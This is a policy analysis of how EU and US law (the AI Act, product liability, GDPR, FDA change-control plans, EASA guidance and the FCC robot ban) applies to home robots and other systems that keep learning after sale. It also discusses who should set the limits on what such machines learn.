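The AI Act applies directly to some machines that are not regulated products. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Recital 55, failures of these components could endanger people on a large scale.

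McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes this as a narrow gateway. A system must be both connected with the infrastructure and a safety component. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people or property.

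A European version of the learned speed limits on Interstate 24 would probably qualify because its signs are meant to warn drivers about queues. It is less clear whether a policy that times traffic lights to reduce delay would qualify. The July 2026 amendment excludes systems used solely for efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The operator could argue that, with a conflict monitor in place, a failure of the learned policy would only lengthen waits, but the possibility of a delayed ambulance would weaken that argument.

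The provider of a road-traffic system can assess it without an outside body. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment does not specify whether years of gradual learning count as a significant change.

Earthquake alerting is not on the list. The nearest category covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or decides where to send emergency services, and a public warning to take cover does neither. Google's alerts therefore seem to fall outside the high-risk rules, despite the failure in Türkiye. A system that automatically closes gas valves when it detects an earthquake might still qualify as a safety component of the gas supply.

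### Liability for what a product learns

The Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product. Anyone injured can claim, including a visitor who never bought the robot or agreed to its terms.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A company could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had programmed its robot to carry a knife.

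Older liability law let manufacturers argue that a defect had not existed when the product left the factory. The new directive still allows this argument for a product such as a kettle, but removes it when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can send updates, which almost every company that sells a connected robot will be able to do.

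The visitor still has to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them. Several rules make this easier:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include training records and safety data.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or malfunctioned obviously in normal use.
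- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor may need to show only that a defect, or its connection with the injury, is likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. In most countries, it can also argue that the best scientific knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. That argument would be difficult to make here, because researchers have already published experiments in which robots and household agents acquired unsafe habits through ordinary practice.

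Under the directive, a claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. According to the recitals, continuous learning can cause such a modification. A robot that keeps learning could therefore remain the manufacturer's responsibility for much longer than an ordinary appliance, and an older robot might come under the new rules after a large enough change.

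### Training on recordings from the home

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what a company may do with recordings used to teach a robot a new skill. An owner who films the kitchen for purely personal purposes is exempt, but a company that collects the recordings to train a fleet needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people recorded, including visitors and carers. It must also tell them how it uses the recordings. If the company collected a recording to let an operator help with the dishes, it must check whether training is compatible with that purpose.

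People can ask a company to delete their data, and can object to its use if the company relies on a legitimate interest, but neither right undoes training that has already happened. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that an authority could order a company to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data. This would be a severe sanction in fleet learning, because every robot would need a replacement policy.

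Data protection law offers less when a robot learns only locally. If the robot trains in the kitchen and sends nothing to the company, a regulator may have little to examine, even though the risk of physical injury is the same.

### Who must act after the knife injury

The answers depend on what the manufacturer planned and on who caused the change.

| How the robot came to carry knives | Foreseen? | Who must reassess it | Who pays the visitor |
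|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer planned for knives and set limits, and the robot learned within them | Yes | No new assessment is due because of the learning itself | The manufacturer, if the robot was defective |
| The manufacturer planned only for crockery, and the robot learned about knives from its owner | No | The manufacturer, in practice | The manufacturer |
| Another company sold a knife-handling add-on without the manufacturer's consent | No | The other company, if the modification is substantial | The other company, and the manufacturer if a defect of its own contributed |
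| The owner removed a software lock at home | No | Nobody under the Machinery Regulation | Possibly the owner under national law, or the manufacturer if the lock was too easy to remove |

The original example belongs in the second row. The robot went beyond its defined task, which the Machinery Regulation forbids, so its control system probably failed to comply from the day it was sold. That breach would also help the visitor, since the court could presume a defect. The manufacturer would have to remove the skill and find out which other robots had learned it.

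In the first row, the manufacturer has done more of what the law requires but could still face a claim. Planning for a change only exempts the manufacturer from a new assessment. People are entitled to expect that a home robot won't swing a knife towards a guest, whether or not the risk assessment mentions knives.

If the manufacturer were American, the visitor could claim from the European importer, which is also liable. If the owner had ignored a warning to keep people out of the kitchen, the visitor could still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the owner. The visitor's own carelessness could reduce the payment.

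The important rule for stopping the robot is the one that confines it to its defined task, since neither the GDPR nor the Product Liability Directive would have stopped it. The rule works best when the task is defined precisely. "Moving crockery and cutlery, except sharp knives" gives engineers a limit they can test, while "household assistance" would allow almost anything.

### Objections from manufacturers, unions and consumer groups

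Manufacturers' main complaint is that they don't know which products need an outside assessment. In September 2025, four industry associations published *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. They represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and equipment for moving goods, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The associations argued that safety decisions affect a machine's basic design, so a late change of interpretation could force engineers to start again. They asked to postpone outside assessment of learned safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission had finished explaining that term in its official guide.

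The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. It considered the Regulation clear enough and noted that nobody could predict when the guide would be ready, so the proposed postponement had no fixed end. It also rejected the argument that assessors must wait for technical standards, since national authorities can approve a notified body by checking its procedures and staff and having it demonstrate its work on test models.

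The unions are right about the open-ended delay, but the definition is less clear than they suggest. In November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that the Commission had published four chapters of its own guide, including one on protecting control systems from tampering, but that the editorial group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. Manufacturers may therefore have only weeks to read that chapter before the rules apply, and the Commission's guide will not be legally binding. A cautious company can avoid the problem by sending any learned safety function for outside assessment, or by using a fixed guard.

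In a second paper in early 2026, the associations dropped their request on AI without giving a reason and asked only for more time on cybersecurity. They estimate that complying with the cybersecurity requirements costs more than €1 million for each basic machine design, which is weak evidence of what it would cost to assess a learned safety function.

Consumer groups have argued that the law leaves too much for injured people to prove. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, campaigned to make manufacturers prove that their products were not defective and to abolish the defence based on the limits of scientific knowledge. Companies replied that reversing the burden of proof would invite weak claims and raise the price of insurance. Lawmakers instead adopted disclosure rules and presumptions, and kept the defence.

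That compromise may be enough for the visitor with the cut arm, because a robot that swings a knife at a guest is plainly malfunctioning. It helps less when the injury is slower or less visible. A carer whose back hurts after months of working around a robot that gradually became more impatient would have to connect the pain to a series of small learned changes. The Machinery Regulation requires the robot to keep its safety-decision data for only one year.

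## Who should set the limits

European law confines a home robot to its defined task, but the manufacturer defines that task. At present, the manufacturer also makes most of the decisions about how much risk is acceptable while the robot learns, who can stop it and whether visitors get a say.

Those who could set the limits differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, how fast they can act and whether they are accountable to people affected by a robot they didn't choose. None does well on all four, so the decisions probably have to be divided among them.

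### The maker and the owner

Jason Corso, a University of Michigan professor who co-founded an AI company, wants developers to give home robots more autonomy one problem at a time. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026) uses cars as the model because they moved from basic cruise control to lane following over about ten years. His advice relies on developers to choose the order and the pace, though he doesn't argue that they should have the final say.

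Makers have the training data, the weights and the fleet's records, and they can act quickly. Waymo took a day to restrict freeway driving in May, but it refused to suspend service around school hours in Austin. A maker of home robots has a further conflict of interest if it needs its customers' recordings to improve the product. Corso notes that early buyers do much of the training work while paying for the robot.

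The threat of lawsuits should make companies more careful, but Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an association for insurance-claims professionals, doubts that American law is ready for robots that keep changing after they are sold. A court can ask whether a product's design was unreasonably dangerous, but it is unclear which version of such a robot's design the court should examine. Stewart thinks an injured person may do better by arguing that the company failed to warn buyers. That could lead to longer warnings without changing what the robots learn.

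1X already leaves several decisions about NEO to the robot's owner, who knows things the company doesn't, such as when a frail parent is staying. The owner can also press stop before the company hears of a problem.

Visitors have no such control. As Stewart points out in his CLM article, federal privacy rules require a parent's verifiable consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. The owner can't give that consent for somebody else's child. Some owners will also prefer a fast robot to a cautious one.

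A reasonable compromise would let owners tighten the limits but not loosen them. They could keep the robot out of the nursery or turn its learning off, but could not raise its speed near people. Few people would want a car's owner to be able to switch off its brakes with an app, even on a private drive, and the same reasoning applies to owners who object that the robot and the house are theirs.

### Agencies that run roads and warning systems

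Drivers on Interstate 24 can't opt out of the speed limits set by its learned policy. The Tennessee Department of Transportation tests each release of the policy and sets the rules around it. The department answers to a state government that drivers who live in Tennessee can vote out. Harold Tobin's worry about governments relying on Google's earthquake alerts is a related argument for public systems.

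A public operator knows its road or its seismometers well, but it may depend on outside researchers to understand the policy. It also tends to evaluate its own project. Tennessee's estimate of the benefits, for example, was far higher than Gu and Han's. This is a good reason to have someone else evaluate the results, but it does little to justify giving control to a company, which would have the same conflict of interest and answer to fewer of the people affected.

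The operator's authority also covers only its own network. Tennessee can restrict what its signs display, but it has no authority over a navigation app that learns to send drivers down a residential street.

### Standards committees and national regulators

A legal limit such as "The robot must be gentle" is useless until someone specifies a maximum force, where to measure it and how to test it. Standards committees write these specifications, and the dispute between European manufacturers and unions was partly about whether outside assessment had to wait until the specifications were finished.

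Committees can take years to reach a decision, as the European Union found with its high-risk AI rules. Manufacturers can also send engineers to long meetings more easily than carers or parents can attend them. Committees are therefore well suited to deciding how to measure grip force, but not how many crushed fingers are acceptable.

Standards organizations have more influence in the United States than their lack of formal power suggests. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible for most household goods. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow it. The commission can seek a recall, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. But companies generally don't need the commission's approval before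 selling or updating a robot.

The European Trade Union Confederation was among the strongest supporters of outside assessment backed by national authorities. Critics usually object that regulators know too little and act too late. Waymo's record partly supports this, since the federal regulator was slow to question the school-bus correction. California's freeway order came much faster because the state controlled Waymo's permits. A regulator for home robots would need the same power to halt operation before investigating, but no such permit exists for home robots.

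### Parliaments and citizens' panels

Corso writes that home robots must work safely and efficiently 99.999% of the time. If this means one serious mistake in every 100,000 chores, a fleet of 10,000 robots doing ten chores a day would make one serious mistake daily. Engineers can estimate that number, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable in return for the housework.

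The best argument for involving elected bodies is that they can demand explanations. After the false earthquake alert in Nevada, California lawmakers demanded to know how it had gone out. But legislators can't review software every week, and companies lobby them. They can set the general rules and leave the details to an agency, as Congress did with medical devices.

Citizens' panels could reach people whom owners and companies overlook. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator, tried a form of this in October 2020, when its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee heard from patients about AI in medical devices and recommended ways to earn their trust, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). An advisory panel has no power of its own, so an agency that sets one up should have to publish a response to each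 recommendation. A panel on home robots would need members who clean, nurse or visit in other people's homes, as well as people who might buy a robot.

Surveys of users are a poor way to decide the limits. Google's survey about its earthquake alerts, for example, left out everyone who should have received an alert but didn't. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Someone might accept "a robot that learns your preferences" but object to "a neighbour's robot that learns from recordings of your children", although both phrases can describe the same machine.

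| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Answerable to people who never chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows the software best | Strong | Hours or days | Mainly through courts and regulators |
| Owner | Knows the home, but rarely the training | Wants the chores done | Immediate, if present | Only informally |
| Road or alert agency | Knows the site; may need help with the policy | Judges its own project | Minutes to days | Yes, through government |
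| Standards committee | Strong on test methods | Common, if makers supply the experts | Years | Hardly |
| National regulator | Depends on access to records | Weaker, but may favour domestic industry | Days to years | Yes, through government |
| Parliament | Broad but not technical | Lobbying and elections | Months to years | Yes, to voters |
| Citizens' panel | Knows how people are affected | Small, if members have no stake | Months | Only if its members represent them |

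### Medical software and approval of a plan

An American maker of medical devices normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety. Since a law of December 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the company can make it without applying again. The plan has three parts:

1. **A description of the changes.** It specifies what the company intends to alter and how the device should perform afterwards.
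2. **A protocol.** It sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. The company has to fix the pass marks in advance.
3. **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, keeps this structure. The 2024 text explicitly covers both changes that people review and changes that the software installs itself, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". American medical regulation therefore allows a policy to keep learning after release, but the maker must know in advance what sort of learning it is asking for.

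An open-ended plan would defeat the purpose. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes a related draft for all medical devices, under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A plan that let a robot learn whatever its owner showed it would not meet that standard.

Here is roughly what plans for two of the machines in earlier sections might contain. The details are invented.

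| Part of the plan | Home robot that loads a dishwasher | Policy that sets speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | How it grasps plates, cups and pans, but nothing sharp | Which limit it chooses at existing signs, with the safety guards unchanged |
| How to test each version | New objects in homes that supplied no training data; a maximum grip force; stopping for people | A month of parallel testing; correct warnings in the rush hour as well as overall |
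| What could go wrong | Broken glass, scalds, crushed fingers | Sudden braking, longer delays, drivers ignoring the signs |

The home robot could install updates automatically if every version passed the tests. But a robot that learned alone in one kitchen would have trouble meeting their requirements. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. A single household can't supply that, but a company whose robots learn continually as a fleet could keep a separate set of homes for testing.

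One rule in the law would be especially useful for robots. A company can often get a new medical device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had an approved plan for changes, the company must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan.

Suppose an update check allows a robot to become one percentage point worse at stopping for people than its previous version. A robot that starts out stopping 99% of the time could pass ten updates in a row and end at 89%. If the check instead compared every update with the first approved version, no update below 98% could pass.

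The FDA's approach to medical software has limits as a model for home robots. Doctors can use biopsies to check software that assesses skin lesions, one of the FDA's examples, but there is no laboratory test for whether a robot frightened a visitor. The FDA's guidance is also not legally binding, and it took more than five years to go from a discussion paper in April 2019 to the final text in December 2024, a period in which home robots could change a great deal.

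### Aviation and the consequences of failure

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, starts instead with how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers give each part of a system an assurance level. For aircraft equipment, the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where the effects would be minor, to E, where safety would not be affected. The higher the level, the more evidence the designer must produce.

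In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, the agency keeps learned components away from the most dangerous jobs:

- For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept no components at levels A or B.
- For unsupervised learning, in the narrow technical sense, it will at first accept applications only at level D.
- It leaves detailed treatment of reinforcement learning to a later issue.

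Air traffic control has its own scale, with similar restrictions. EASA explains that methods for proving the safety of unsupervised learning are less mature, particularly for showing how well a model will perform on unseen data. The agency plans to revisit the limits as it gains experience. This is sensible because the permitted uses can expand as the evidence improves.

The guidance also sorts systems by how much authority they have. At level 1, the system assists a person, who takes every action. At level 2, it can act by itself, but a person keeps full oversight and can override it. At level 3, it decides and acts while a person only monitors from a distance, or with nobody involved. The current guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

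By analogy, the policy on Interstate 24 would be at level 3, since it posts speed limits without anyone directing it and also learned by reinforcement learning. A traffic controller that fitted the current guidance would either suggest limits to an operator or post them while an operator watched closely enough to override them. Watching so many signs would keep the operator very busy. A home robot working while its owner is out would also be at level 3.

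Household robots would still be allowed to learn some things on their own. A robot could group its records of wheel resistance to tell carpet from tile, because a mistake would only leave a floor badly cleaned. It would not be allowed to use unlabelled recordings to train the network that recognises toddlers, because a failure could cause a serious injury.

Designers must also provide what EASA calls learning assurance, which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model works well enough in new conditions. The agency wants systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. Learning in service would be hard to reconcile with this approach unless designers updated the evidence as the model changed.

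The two models fit together quite well. The aviation approach could determine which functions may learn, and an approved plan could govern those that do. For example, a plan might cover how a robot learns to grasp plates, while its force limit and emergency stop would stay fixed.

Requiring heavy assurance for every robot vacuum cleaner would be excessive. Aviation can afford it partly because one approved design carries many passengers, whereas a small robotics company might spend more on paperwork than on engineering. An assessment based on consequences would require less assurance for a light machine with no arms, because few of its functions could seriously hurt anyone.

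### The American ban on new foreign robots

The strongest recent American measure on robots came from the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and contains almost nothing about learning. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a national security threat. New models of listed equipment can't get the radio authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them.

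Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* sets out the definition. A device is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- it can move or navigate on the ground;
- it operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands or its sensors;
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station;
- it has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

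The software can include model weights, whether they are on the robot or on a distant server. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that later guidance confirmed the definition covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and a policy fellow at Consumer Reports says it also covers toys that move around by themselves. It excludes connected cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, fixed industrial robots and certain medical devices. It also doesn't cover traffic signs or phones, because they don't move themselves.

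In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) explains that people can keep the robots they own and shops can still sell models that are already authorised. The ban also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, which is odd for a measure based on national security.

According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as foreign-produced, and falls under the ban, unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered in 2029 or later. Parts from allied countries don't count as American.

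A robot assembled in Ohio from $10,000 worth of components, $6,000 worth of them American, would count as foreign. If the maker replaced $600 worth of imported motors with American ones, the American share would rise to 66% and the ban would no longer apply, even though the robot's cameras, network connection and learning software would be the same. 1X has a factory in California, but a new model of NEO would have to meet the same test.

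### Security, trade and the missing rules on learning

The security concern is real. According to the FCC notice, the government agencies behind the ban warned that hostile actors could take control of robots or use them to watch Americans. Sidley reports that the agencies' evidence included a flaw found in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots. But such flaws come from poor security, and making robots in America doesn't prevent them.

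The trade motive is also fairly open. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* supports the measure and calls it primarily a security action, but also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American manufacturers. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the ban as formally neutral between countries but widely understood to be aimed at China.

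A company has until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War for an exemption. According to Sidley, the application covers ownership, supply chains and the origin of the robot's design and software. The applicant must also state how many people it will hire, how many square feet of American factory space it will add and how much it will invest. These answers could help the department judge a security risk or bring jobs to the United States, but they would not show whether the robot stops slowing down near a child as it learns. By October, Intel had obtained a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

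The ban would have unintentionally stopped software updates, including security fixes, for robots already in American homes, because existing rules prohibit even minor modifications to equipment on the Covered List. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029, including updates that keep the robots working.

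It is unclear whether this covers an update that teaches a robot to iron, or whether a policy that retrains itself in the home counts as a modification. The rules concern the characteristics a maker reported when it applied for authorisation, which for the FCC are mainly about radio performance. An update could therefore make a robot much rougher with people without causing any problem under the rules. If the waiver ended without a replacement, the maker could not correct that fault.

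China has used a different power, one more directly connected to training. In November 2026, the Swiss engineering company ABB confirmed that Chinese regulators had blocked the $5.375 billion sale of its robotics division to SoftBank. Wessling (2026), in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*, cites a Financial Times report that the authorities were worried about robot data going abroad and being used to train AI models there.

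The decision was about who may own the data and where the data may go. ABB's robots can presumably keep supplying training data under their present owner, and none of the reported reasons concerns injuries or the testing of updates. The decision shows that a government can treat robot recordings as important enough to stop a multibillion-dollar deal, but the people in such recordings have had no comparable power over their use.

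Both measures were at least quick. The FCC acted one day after it received the agencies' findings, because the law requires it to act once a finding arrives. A safety regulator could work the same way, with a legal duty to suspend an update as soon as an expert body reports a serious danger.

### Where nobody clearly decides

No US regulator clearly has to approve a learned change to a home robot before it takes effect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act once it learns of a hazard, and the FCC regulates the robot's radio transmissions. The FDA would be involved only if the robot counted as a medical device. The same robot might therefore need an approved plan for learned changes if its maker sold it to treat or assist patients, but not if its maker sold it to do their laundry.

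Stewart's CLM article concludes that the United States has no coherent framework for these robots. Insurance may not fill the gap. A homeowner's policy might pay if a robot injures a visitor, but probably not if it records a visitor without permission. A manufacturer's policy may not allow for a product that changes after sale, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. Insurers could eventually insist on fixed force limits or saved versions of the software. They would have less reason to address harms that seldom lead to a claim, such as a carer's discomfort at feeling watched.

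Oversight of phone-based earthquake alerts is even less certain. Where no public system issues warnings, Google sets the alert threshold itself, and the European high-risk rules don't seem to apply. A country with no warning system of its own may also lack an agency with the staff or data to question Google's decisions.

A government could still ask Google to publish its threshold and its records of large earthquakes, and to give notice of any change to the algorithm. None of this would delay an alert. Small countries would have little leverage if Google refused, since their only sanction might be to block a service that could save lives. They could bargain better as a group, perhaps through an existing international body for seismology or disaster warning.

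The first step is easier for home robots, because Congress could name one agency to receive reports of injuries and near misses, see the maker's update records and order a software rollback. The agency would not need to approve every release, but it would need the authority to block a new one while a robot that had hurt somebody was still running the previous version.
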